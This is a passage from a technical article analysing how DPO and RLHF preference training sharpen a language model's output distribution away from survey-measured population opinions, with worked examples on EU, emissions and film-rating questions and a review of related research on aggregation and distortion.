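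The calculation also explains why they observed a negative margin throughout training on pairs whose preferred answer was the minority view. If "somewhat good" has a margin of 0.847 over "somewhat bad", the pair that prefers "somewhat bad" must have a margin of −0.847. Even a policy that matched the public perfectly could have negative margins on minority pairs, so they are not by themselves a sign of failure.

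### From pairs to the whole distribution

Write p for the target distribution. With pairs made as above, answer i beats answer j with odds of p_i to p_j, for every i and j. Putting those odds into the condition for a single pair, dividing by β and removing the logarithms gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(i)}{\pi^*(j)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)}\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{1/\beta} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \pi^*(i) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\; p_i^{\,1/\beta}$$

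The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side is calculated for each answer and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Raising the shares to a power above one and rescaling them is called sharpening, because it makes the largest share larger and leaves less for the others. Every β below 1 sharpens the target.

The result agrees with the formula that Rafailov and colleagues inverted to obtain the DPO loss. For any scores r, the policy that maximises the expected score minus the KL penalty is

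$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Setting each answer's score to log p_i makes the exponential p_i^{1/β}.

One policy can meet the condition for every pair because the log-odds add up. The log-odds of "somewhat good" against "very bad" equal those of "somewhat good" against "somewhat bad" plus those of "somewhat bad" against "very bad". Since this policy minimises the loss on every pair at once, how often each pair appears makes no difference. The formula does not describe some populations, because no single score per answer can fit their comparisons. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the best policy can be independent of sampling in this way when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but warn that this independence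 is fragile and does not hold for preferences in general.

The formula also works for full texts if labellers choose by stance alone. DPO then weights every wording of a belief by the same factor, p_b^{1/β}, so the belief's total probability is proportional to its reference probability times that factor. If labellers also care about phrasing, DPO sharpens the distribution over phrasings too. Suppose 60% prefer one way of saying "somewhat good" to another that is equally likely under the reference. At β = 0.1, the fully trained model picks the favoured phrasing 98% of the time.

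Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the two-answer version for both RLHF and DPO. In their example, 80% of a population prefers one answer and 20% prefers the other. At β = 0.1, the policy raises these 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, about a million to one, so it gives the majority answer 99.9999% of the time. They report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which means powers from 10 to 100. They also extend the result to several answers by assuming the Plackett–Luce model, a generalisation of Bradley–Terry, with p as the share of people who like an answer best.

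The next table applies the two-answer formula to other splits, with a reference policy that favours neither answer.

| Share preferring the first answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues consider two synonyms between which a person has no strong preference, and conclude that the trained model would choose one of them nearly every time. With a neutral reference, this is true at β = 0.01 even if the preference is only 51% to 49%. At β = 0.1, the same preference produces only a 60–40 split, and an exact tie stays a tie. DPO amplifies clear majorities far more, such as the 56% to 24% lead in the climate survey.

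### The European Union question, worked through

The percentages below come from putting the survey's shares into the formula, not from measuring a trained model. The table includes three reference policies: one that gives all five answers equally often, one that already matches the American public, and one that leans towards "somewhat bad" (50%, against 20% for "somewhat good" and 10% for each of the others).

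| Reference policy | β | Very good | Somewhat good | Somewhat bad | Very bad | Don't know or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 6% | 56% | 24% | 8% | 6% |
| Uniform | 0.1 | under 0.01% | 99.98% | 0.02% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Matches the public | 1 | 0.9% | 81.5% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Matches the public | 0.1 | under 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
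| Leans to "somewhat bad" | 1 | 2.4% | 44.4% | 47.6% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Leans to "somewhat bad" | 0.1 | under 0.01% | 99.95% | 0.05% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Only the first row returns the survey. A uniform reference contributes nothing of its own, and at β = 1 the power is one.

When the reference model already matches the public, DPO training on comparisons with the same shares moves the model away from those shares, though a developer might reasonably expect it to stay where it is. Training counts the public's opinion twice, once through the reference and once through the comparisons. At β = 1 each supplies one factor of p, so the result is proportional to p² and "somewhat good" rises from 56% to 81.5%. At β = 0.1 the power is 11, and the model outputs "somewhat bad" about once in 11,000 answers and "very bad", the view of 8% of Americans, about once in two billion. Its total variation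 distance from the survey is 0.44, the same to two decimal places as that of a model that only outputs "somewhat good".

A much larger β reduces the double counting but doesn't eliminate it. At β = 10, a hundred times the value Yao and colleagues used in their experiments, "somewhat good" is still at 59.4%, and the comparisons have almost no influence on the model.

### Sharpening and reference bias

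The table shows two distortions. Sharpening, which depends on β, exaggerates any lead an answer has in the comparisons. Reference bias carries the starting model's leanings into the result. At β = 1 there is no sharpening, but the starting model's leaning still puts "somewhat bad" ahead of the majority view. At β = 0.1 that leaning hardly matters, because the effect of sharpening is much larger. It would matter more if the answers were nearly tied in the comparisons, because the sharpened lead would then be small.

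Adjusting β therefore trades one distortion for the other. The formula returns the target only if the reference is proportional to p raised to the power 1 − 1/β. At β = 1, that is the uniform distribution. At β = 0.1, it is p to the power −9, so the reference model would have to give the most popular answer only about once in a billion tries, and nobody has a model like that.

Xiao and colleagues isolate reference bias. Earlier researchers had often blamed skewed outputs on the reward model, either because one score could not express many people's preferences or because the reward model had overfitted its data. Xiao and colleagues assume a perfect reward model, one that represents human preferences fully, and show that the bias remains. At β = 1 with two answers, the trained policy's probability for the first is

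$$p_{\mathrm{trained}}(y_1) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)\,p_{\mathrm{reward}}(y_1)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)\,p_{\mathrm{reward}}(y_1) + p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\,p_{\mathrm{reward}}(y_2)}$$

Suppose people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, and the starting model favours apples by 80% to 20%. The trained model then says "apples" 90% of the time, even though the reward model is exactly right. The trained model matches the reward model only if the starting model is evenly split. Using other f-divergences to measure distance from the starting model does not remove the bias. This argument concerns RLHF, but it also applies to DPO when the Bradley–Terry model holds, because the two methods then have the same best policy, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove.

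In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model gives one of two answers almost no probability, and the trained model almost never produces it. To find out how common such lopsided references are, they had Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B each write two responses to every prompt in a dataset, then calculated how the reference model divided its probability between the two. The shares clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's preferences for the same pairs were much more evenly spread.

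They suspect response length is the cause, though they say the exact reason is unclear. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of about one half, adding 20 tokens makes a response about a million times less likely. Two responses of different lengths will therefore nearly always have very unequal probabilities.

That explanation also limits what the experiment shows about opinions. A belief's share is the total probability of all the texts that express it, so one long and one short text can differ a millionfold in probability even if the reference model divides its answers evenly between the beliefs they express. The pile-up is therefore good evidence that the reference model dominates the choice between two particular texts, but much weaker evidence that it excludes minority beliefs. Measuring bias in the beliefs themselves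 would require adding up the probabilities of the texts that express each one or, as in Yao and colleagues' set-up, reading the probability of a label that comes before the text.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. This is easy to misread, because the penalty is also all that keeps the model from giving a single answer every time. Their more precise point is that the penalty does two jobs with one coefficient. It can be split as

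$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\, H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is large when the policy gives answers that are unlikely under the reference. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which the objective rewards. A developer who lowers β to let the model move away from the reference also lowers the reward for variety. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two terms separate weights.

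### Limited data, limited models and repeated rounds

The formula assumes unlimited comparisons that cover every answer, a model that can represent any distribution over the answers, and training that runs until the loss reaches its minimum. Real training meets none of these conditions fully.

Limited data can make the result more extreme. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider an answer that 80% of people prefer. With only a few comparisons, it may win all of them (the chance is 51% with three). The observed preference is then 100%, its log-odds are infinite, and the loss keeps falling as the losing answer's probability approaches zero. No choice of β prevents this, so the penalty no longer keeps the model close to the reference.

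With five answers, the same thing happens to any answer that is sometimes rejected and never preferred. Yao and colleagues' smaller American dataset has 14,321 training pairs from 469 questions, or about thirty per question. With thirty pairs made from the climate survey, "very good" has about a 16% chance of never being the preferred answer. Training a language model on many questions at once should soften the effect, since a view missing from one question's pairs may appear in those of a similar question.

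In RLHF, developers regularise the reward model, so in practice its scores never become infinite. The regularised model underestimates rewards, which keeps the final policy closer to the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this accidental safeguard because it has no reward model. The two methods may therefore behave differently on the same data even though they have the same theoretical optimum.

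A model's limited capacity could also push it towards fewer answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) treats penalised training as an attempt to match a target distribution, which is the reference distribution reweighted by the exponentiated scores. If the model cannot represent that target, training moves it towards the nearest distribution it can represent, and Dymetman argues that a small β then drives it towards a few high-scoring outputs. This analysis covers reinforcement learning with answers marked right or wrong. DPO's loss measures nearness differently, so the argument is only suggestive for DPO.

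Many developers train in rounds, using each round's policy as the reference for the next, which sharpens the distribution further. If the shares in the comparisons stay the same and every round reaches its minimum, n rounds produce the starting reference times p^{n/β}, the same result as one round with β divided by n. This distorts even the one favourable case in the table, a uniform reference with β = 1. The first round returns the survey distribution, but the second raises "somewhat good" to 81.5% and the third to 92.2%.

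Chen and colleagues studied such loops more generally, mainly for a related method, Identity Preference Optimization, and extended the analysis to DPO. When updates are aggressive and most of the new comparisons come from the current model's own answers, the policy can collapse towards extreme solutions, or oscillate if preferences are circular. They also identified settings that guarantee the process settles down, so iterative training doesn't always lead to collapse.

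### Stopping early

Developers rarely train until the loss reaches its minimum, so the 99.99% figure arguably describes a model nobody would deploy. Stopping early keeps the policy closer to the survey's shares. As a rough approximation, if training stops when every margin has reached the same fraction f of its final value, the policy is proportional to the reference times p^{f/β}. At β = 0.1 and f = 0.1, a reference that matches the public gives 81.5% for "somewhat good" instead of 99.99%. A uniform reference with the same stopping point gives the survey's shares exactly.

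Training can therefore reach the right distribution and then move past it to the wrong one, and it is difficult to know when to stop. In the uniform case, the policy that matches the survey has a margin of only 0.085 between "somewhat good" and "somewhat bad". That margin implies a preference of 52%, while the comparisons contain a preference of 70%, so the matched policy is badly undertrained by the standard of the DPO loss. The usual rule of stopping when the loss on held-out comparisons no longer improves would let training continue well past this point, because those comparisons contain the same 70% preference.

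A developer could instead stop training when the model's distribution is closest to the survey's. But this requires the survey data, and training on that data would be more direct. The best stopping point also depends on the starting model. If the reference model already matches the public, it should get no DPO training. Xiao and colleagues similarly conclude that early stopping in RLHF, which they say OpenAI appears to use, reduces the bias but cannot eliminate it, because the training target is still biased.

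They are more sympathetic to small values of β than their theory suggests. A learned reward model is usually imperfect, and dividing its scores by β may bring them closer to the true ones. If the learned scores were only a tenth as far apart as they should be, β = 0.1 would correct them exactly. This defence is reasonable for RLHF, where the reward model exists before anyone chooses β. It is harder to apply to DPO, where β is part of the loss that fits the scores. Full training brings the margin between the scores to the log-odds of the preference, whatever the value of β.

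### Disagreement as labelling error

Another defence is that sharpening is often useful, because labellers get tired, misread answers and click the wrong button. Suppose one answer really is better and each labeller independently gets the comparison wrong 20% of the time. The data then show an 80–20 split, but nobody wants a model that gives the worse answer a fifth of the time. Slocum and colleagues point out that sharpening removes such errors much as a majority vote does. At β = 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, which is what Bayes' rule would give from even odds if ten such labellers had all chosen the same answer.

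Slocum and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies in which raters disagree 37% of the time, and they cite work that attributes much of this disagreement to random noise. They suggest that the noise is one reason quality fell when they moved their own method closest to proportional shares. On easy and medium mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, ordinary DPO did better than their more varied models. On the hardest problems, variety helped once the models had many attempts. If 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use one technique and 40% use another, a sharpened model may try the first technique every time, including on problems that need the second.

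The defence fails where the disagreement is real, and DPO cannot distinguish real disagreement from rater error. A 37% rate of disagreement would arise if every pair had a better answer and each rater missed it about 24% of the time, or if raters made no mistakes and every pair divided the population 76 to 24. The comparisons would look the same in both cases, and the loss would have the same minimum. At β = 0.1, with a neutral reference, the model would give the majority answer more than 99.99% of the time. This would correct the raters' mistakes in the first case, but in the second it would nearly eliminate the opinion of about a quarter of the population from the model's answers.

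## What pairwise comparisons cannot reveal about a population

When the formula for DPO's optimum reproduced the American survey exactly, it relied on pairs that Yao and colleagues made as if only people who held one of the two views took part. Real labellers whose favourite answer is missing still choose whichever of the two they dislike less. This brings their second and third choices into the data, and then there may be no β that gives the right shares.

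Suppose survey respondents rank three options for their country's emissions policy: cut emissions faster (A), keep to the current pace (B) or slow down (C). 45% rank them A, B, C and another 45% rank them C, B, A. The remaining 10% put B first and split evenly on the other two. B beats A by 55 to 45 because the respondents who rank C first also prefer B to A. B beats C by the same margin, and A and C tie.

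B's score therefore ends up log(55/45), or 0.20, above the other two. Putting that into the formula for DPO's optimum, with a uniform reference, gives these answers:

| | A (faster) | B (current pace) | C (slower) | Total variation from first choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 31% | 38% | 31% | 0.28 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 11% | 79% | 11% | 0.69 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 0.90 |
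| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.23 |

Sharpening makes the error worse but doesn't cause it. Raising β reduces the sharpening, but B's share only falls towards the one-third that the reference model gives it, which is still more than three times the share of people who rank B first.

Checking how well the model fits the comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem. Bradley–Terry scores of 0.20 for B and 0 for A and C reproduce all three percentages exactly, so no model could achieve a lower loss on new comparisons.

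A researcher who used the model at β = 0.1 to simulate the public would conclude that most people want to keep the current pace (B), when nine in ten want a change. B may well still be a reasonable recommendation from a chatbot, since nobody ranks it last.

### Different populations with identical comparisons

A better loss can't recover the 45/10/45 split from the same data, because the comparisons don't determine it. For example, a polarised population, in which half the people rank the options A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, splits 50/50 on every pair of options. So does an evenly spread population, in which a sixth of the people hold each of the six possible rankings.

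| Population | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarised | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Evenly spread | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If each person labels one randomly chosen pair and the dataset doesn't record who labelled what, every label is a fair coin toss in both populations, so both produce any given dataset with the same probability. Any training procedure will therefore produce the same policy for both on average, and that policy can match the first choices of at most one of them. This is true for every loss that depends only on anonymous pairs, however many pairs are collected.

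Different populations can produce the same pairwise results even when no comparison is tied. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two populations in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by two to one. In the first, a third of the people rank the options A > B > C, a third B > A > C and a third C > A > B, so first choices split evenly. In the second, two thirds rank them A > B > C and one third C > B > A, so nobody puts B first.

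Pairwise comparisons do limit the share of people who could rank each answer first. Anyone who ranks B first will choose B in every comparison, so the share of such people can't exceed the lowest percentage B gets against any rival. Kim and colleagues use this to set an upper limit on each answer's share. For the emissions question, the limits are 45% for A, 55% for B and 45% for C. The shares must add up to 100%, and A and C can total at most 90%, so B's share is at least 10%.

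Both ends of that range are possible. In the original population, 10% put B first. Suppose instead that 55% put B first and are split evenly on whether they prefer A or C, while the other 45% put B last and are split evenly between A and C as their first choice. B again beats each rival 55 to 45, and A and C again tie. The same comparisons could therefore come from a population where B is a fringe position or from one where a majority puts it first.

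As a cautious response to this uncertainty, Kim and colleagues propose giving each answer a probability in proportion to the upper limit on its share. On the emissions question, this produces 31%, 38% and 31%, the same as DPO at β = 1. Every answer is then guaranteed at least 69% of its true share, whatever that share is. The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. With M answers and every comparison tied, no method that learns from pairwise comparisons can guarantee each answer more than 2/M of its true share, which is a fifth for ten answers.

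All of this depends on the pairs being anonymous. If the dataset showed that the same person had labelled two pairs, the populations in the table would be easy to tell apart. In the polarised population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, compared with only a third of those who prefer A to B in the evenly spread one. Collecting full rankings would also distinguish them.

### DPO as a Borda count

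Because pairwise comparisons do not determine what share of the population holds each view, any loss must combine people's votes by some rule, whether or not the developer chose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the rule that ordinary preference learning follows. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions the labeller followed.

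The rule is the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option points for its position on each ballot. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Per hundred people, B earns 110 points on the emissions question, and A and C earn 95 each. An equivalent definition uses pairs, and makes the Borda count of an answer a its average chance of winning against a randomly chosen answer b:

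$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \Pr(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of answers, and an answer compared with itself counts as half a win. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank answers in the same order as their Borda counts, but the result does not cover the size of the scores. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model free to give any answer any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that the loss has a minimum.

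The reason is visible in the condition for the minimum. Leaving out the small penalty, the scores s stop moving when, for every answer i,

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} \Pr(i \text{ beats } j)$$

The left side adds up the win rates that the model predicts for the answer, and the right side adds up the actual ones. Training can therefore get every individual comparison wrong as long as each answer's average is right. In Kim and colleagues' two-to-one populations, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by two to one (66.7%). A single set of scores that fit the first two results would require A to beat C by four to one. The model that satisfies the condition instead predicts 61.5% for A over B, 61.5% for B over C and 71.8% for A over C. All three are wrong, but A's average is still the correct 66.7%. At β = 1 with a uniform reference, the policy is then about 50% A,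 31% B and 19% C, which matches neither population's first choices.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to DPO. The ratio of an answer's new probability to its reference probability follows the Borda order. An answer with the highest Borda count gains the most in proportion, but it may still be rare after training if it was very rare before.

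Pairs can also be drawn unevenly. An answer's Borda count depends on which answers it is compared with, so the choice of pairs affects the ranking even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user, one preferring answer 1 and the other preferring answer 2. DPO slightly favours answer 2. When they add a third answer that is nobody's favourite, answer 1's Borda count becomes about 0.62 and answer 2's about 0.55, so DPO now favours answer 1, even though no user's preference between the two has changed.

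To test how often this might matter for real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, estimated how much each group of respondents valued each answer, and calculated Borda counts under different ways of drawing pairs. Changing how pairs were drawn could alter the ranking on 306 questions and the top answer on 136. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With evenly drawn pairs, "not too likely" came first, though it was the second or third preference of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither. These results were calculated from a model of choice rather than from collected comparisons, so the exact counts should be treated with some caution, but the electric vehicle result has the same cause as B's victory on the emissions question.

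The Borda count also gives labellers a reason to lie. Kim and colleagues describe a population where 30% rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 1, 3, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Answer 1 wins the Borda count, even though answer 2 has the most first choices. If answer 2's supporters pretend to rank answer 1 last, answer 2 wins. A developer who trusted the comparisons would then be fitting the model to strategic rankings instead of the labellers' actual preferences.

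Voting theorists have long known about such problems. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treat preference training as one of many cases in which a loss function works as a voting rule, though its designers did not mean to choose one.

### Users with different reward functions

People in the examples so far had fixed rankings, while DPO assumes that choices are partly random. The difficulty remains even if every person follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly but different people have different scores. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not, in general, a Bradley–Terry model.

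Suppose half of the labellers are indifferent and choose at random, while the other half give A, B and C scores of 4, 2 and 0. Overall, A then beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C 69% of the time. A single set of scores that matched both figures would imply that A beats C 83% of the time. The true figure is 74%, because the indifferent half choose A only 50% of the time, however far apart the other half score the answers. Since σ is curved, averaging people's choice probabilities gives a different result from averaging their scores and then applying σ.

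Shirali and colleagues want the policy to maximise the average reward across user types, minus the usual penalty for diverging from the reference policy. They argue that only a weighted sum of the types' rewards makes the problem well defined. Adding ten points to all of one type's rewards doesn't change that type's choices, so pairwise comparisons can't determine this constant. An aggregate such as the reward of the worst-off type would depend on it.

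Anonymous comparisons don't even reveal which answer has the highest average reward. One proof takes any population and adds indifferent people, while scaling up the original members' rewards to keep the averages the same. For example, if the original members are now one in a thousand, their rewards are multiplied by a thousand. Almost all the comparisons are then random, because they come from indifferent people. With enough indifferent people added, any two populations produce nearly the same comparisons, even if their average rewards differ.

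Information about the annotators helps, and Shirali and colleagues examine two amounts of it. With the smaller amount, the developer knows that the same person labelled two comparisons. Those linked labels let the developer estimate how much reward differences vary across people and add a correction to the DPO loss. The correction is approximate and becomes unreliable when people differ a great deal.

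With the larger amount, someone of every user type labels every pair. A loss can then be consistent, meaning that with enough data it leads to the policy with the best penalised average reward. The trick is to keep only the pairs on which all the types agree. Write Δ_u for the reward of answer 2 minus the reward of answer 1 for type u. The log-odds that a unanimous vote goes to answer 2 are

$$\log \frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \sum_u \Delta_u$$

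which is the number of types times the average difference. So training on unanimous pairs, with the margin multiplied by the number of types, recovers the average reward.

Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three user types, every consistent loss for direct preference optimisation must discard the pairs on which the types disagree. If four types each split evenly on a pair and vote independently, they are unanimous 12.5% of the time. With ten types, the figure drops to 0.2%. Types with strongly opposed views would agree even less often. Each pair needs one label per type, so with ten evenly split types a developer would need about 5,000 labels for every pair kept. They suggest instead training a separate reward model for each type and relabelling the data with the average, which uses every label but requires training and storing several models.

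Researchers tested the unanimous-pair loss on Llama-3-8B, using chatbot conversations relabelled by three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. DPO trained on anonymous labels ordered 67.4% of test pairs the same way as the true average reward, and the new loss raised this to 71.7%. The gain was modest, and the researchers avoided the main difficulty by redrawing the simulated votes for each pair until all three types agreed, which isn't possible with real people.

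Consistency here means recovering the policy with the best average reward, and that policy need not give each answer in proportion to the share of people who hold it. Shirali and colleagues say that trained policies should not be used to elicit or represent a population's preferences, even when the estimation is consistent. They regard such a policy as a tool for making decisions.

### How far average satisfaction can fall

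In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average satisfaction a method can lose because it works from comparisons. They assume that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose between two answers by a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities. The parameter k measures how reliably those choices follow the utilities. (The paper calls it β, but it describes the labellers and is unrelated to the β that sets DPO's penalty.) If k is 4.6, a person whose utilities for two answers are 1 and 0 picks the better one 99% of the time.

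A method's distortion is the best average utility that any policy could reach at the permitted distance from the reference, divided by the average utility that the method reaches, in the worst possible population and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. The bounds depend on the quantity

$$D(k) = \frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

which is 2.34 when k is 4.6. The table gives the results, including those for Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a majority of comparisons.

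| Method | No limit on distance from the reference | Limited distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least D(k) with many answers | at least D(k) with many answers |
| NLHF | D(k) | D(k) |
| RLHF and DPO | more than D(k), at most D(k)²; at least about k when k is large | can grow exponentially with k; unbounded for some ways of pairing answers |

The lower limit for all methods comes from another population. A small minority gives one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the majority gives the special answer 0 and every other answer some tiny utility. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every pair splits 50–50, so no method can find the special answer, even though it has the highest average utility. At k = 4.6, NLHF is guaranteed at least 43% of the best possible average. For DPO without a distance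 limit, squaring D(k) gives an upper bound of about 5.5, which guarantees only 18%.

Oddly, the bounds are more favourable when people choose less reliably. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, explain that perfectly reliable choices hide how strongly a person feels, because someone who barely prefers A and someone who strongly prefers it both pick it every time. With noisier choices, the person who cares more picks A more consistently, so the data partly reflect the strength of the preference.

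The exponential result for DPO requires a particular mismatch between the pairs being compared and the reference policy. Suppose there are three answers, a, b and c. Most people love c, get a little value from a and get none from b, while a tiny minority loves only b. Almost every comparison involving a or b is against c. Both nearly always lose to c, but b's few supporters can give it a slightly better record than a, so b gets the higher score. If the reference policy almost never produces c, and the limit on distance from that policy keeps c rare, the choice is effectively between a and b. DPO then picks b, even though most people prefer a.

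Developers often draw both answers in a pair from the reference policy, which would rule out this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave that case open, and the only lower bound they know for it is the milder one in the middle column of the table. They also treat DPO and RLHF as equivalent, which is true with unlimited data and a fully flexible model. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues have since analysed RLHF with clipped rewards in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, and they call it "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the subtitle. DPO has no separate reward model whose output a developer could clip before training the policy, so it isn't clear that this favourable result extends to DPO. The exponential bound is best read as a warning about carelessly chosen pairs rather than an estimate of how DPO usually performs.

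Information about each user helps. Given each user's group memberships, a method from Brodkey and colleagues achieves the optimal bound for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test using human ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the method's distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

### Satisfying people and matching their shares

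Low distortion concerns average satisfaction, which is a different goal from distributional pluralism. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people and two answers, where each type gets a utility of 1 from its own answer and 0 from the other. A model that doesn't know whom it is talking to achieves an average utility of one half whether it always gives the same answer or mixes the two, but only an even mix matches the population.

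When the split is uneven, satisfying the most people conflicts with matching the population. Suppose 60% of people are satisfied only by answer 1 and 40% only by answer 2. A model that always gives answer 1 satisfies 60% of them, but its total variation distance from the population is 0.40. A model that matches the shares satisfies only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). More generally, without a limit on the distance from the reference model, some single answer always gives at least as much average utility as any mix.

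On the emissions question, NLHF without a distance limit would always answer "keep the current pace", because B beats both rivals. Although this method has the best possible distortion, it misses the first-choice shares by 0.90, further than DPO does at β = 0.1. Whether people would be satisfied with that answer depends on how much they value their second choice, which the rankings don't show. If everyone gets a utility of 1 from their first choice, 0.9 from their second and 0 from their last, always answering B yields an average of 0.91, against 0.54 for matching the shares. If a second choice is worth only 0.1, always answering B yields 0.19, against 0.43 for matching. People who always pick the option they rank higher would produce the same comparisons in both cases.

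DPO can also match the population more closely than the policy that is best on average. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third slightly favour medium ones. They object that DPO promotes mediocrity because it ranks medium summaries first, while the average reward ranks them last. With their numbers, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, DPO would produce medium summaries 36% of the time, close to the 33% of users who prefer them. The policy with the best penalised average reward would produce them about 2% of the time. DPO gets close only because the three lengths nearly tie in the comparisons, but its result is still better for matching the share of users who prefer each length.

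Kim and colleagues measured both satisfaction and proportionality in the same experiments. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on ten questions about favourite colours, using 10,000 comparisons from 1,000 simulated people. They measured satisfaction by the win rate, the chance that a person prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's. To measure proportionality, they divided the model's probability of naming each colour by the share of people who put it first, and took the lowest result. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the model never names some group's favourite. DPO had a win rate of 86% and a proportionality of 0.0000. Kim and colleagues' own method, at its most proportional setting, had a win rate of 62% and a proportionality of 0.09, so the worst-served colour still got less than a tenth of its proportional share.

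On a larger set of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 simulated labellers who differed in expertise or stylistic taste, the methods' results were much closer. For expertise, DPO had a win rate of 77% and a proportionality score of 0.13, against 76% and 0.14 for the most proportional setting. For style, DPO had 85% and 0.38, against 84% and 0.50. Kim and colleagues suspect that noise in GPT-4.1's sorting of the answers made the difference harder to see. These tests also had only two groups per category, so there were fewer small groups that could be underrepresented than in the test with ten colours.

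## The test on national opinions and film ratings

Kim and colleagues tested DPO on simulated people, whereas Yao and colleagues took their targets from real surveys and film ratings and measured how far a model's beliefs were from those targets before and after training. DPO increased the distance, while the alternative they proposed, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), reduced it. Their study, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, remains the most direct experiment on the subject.

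### The data and the models

The main task used GlobalOpinionQA questions for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. People don't usually ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so Yao and colleagues generated synthetic dialogues from the survey items. In a conference talk, they gave the example of a question about whether having products available from all over the world is good or bad for the country. In their illustration, 10% of people think this is very good, 50% somewhat good, 30% somewhat bad and 10% very bad. A reply for "somewhat good" describes the variety as a sign of growth, while a reply for "somewhat bad" welcomes the choice but expresses concern about the local economy.

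The models first produced one of six special tokens that marked the belief, then described that belief in words, and then gave the reply. The probabilities of the six tokens therefore give the model's belief shares directly.

Yao and colleagues drew preferred beliefs in proportion to their shares in the survey and rejected ones at random, so "somewhat good" would be preferred in 62.5% of its pairs with "somewhat bad".

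This is a favourable test for DPO, because anyone could recover the shares from such pairs by counting how often each belief was preferred. With about thirty pairs per question, the count would be somewhat noisy but correct on average.

The second task used Amazon film reviews written by real people, with each reviewer's rating as the belief and the distribution of ratings as the target. Ratings are a good test because some films divide their audiences. Suppose 45% of reviewers give a film five stars, 35% give it one star, and the rest choose ratings in between. With a neutral reference policy and full training at β = 0.1, DPO would turn that ten-point lead into a split of about 92% to 8% between five stars and one star, which would make a divisive film appear widely liked. The target describes only people who chose to post a review, who may differ from everyone who saw the film.

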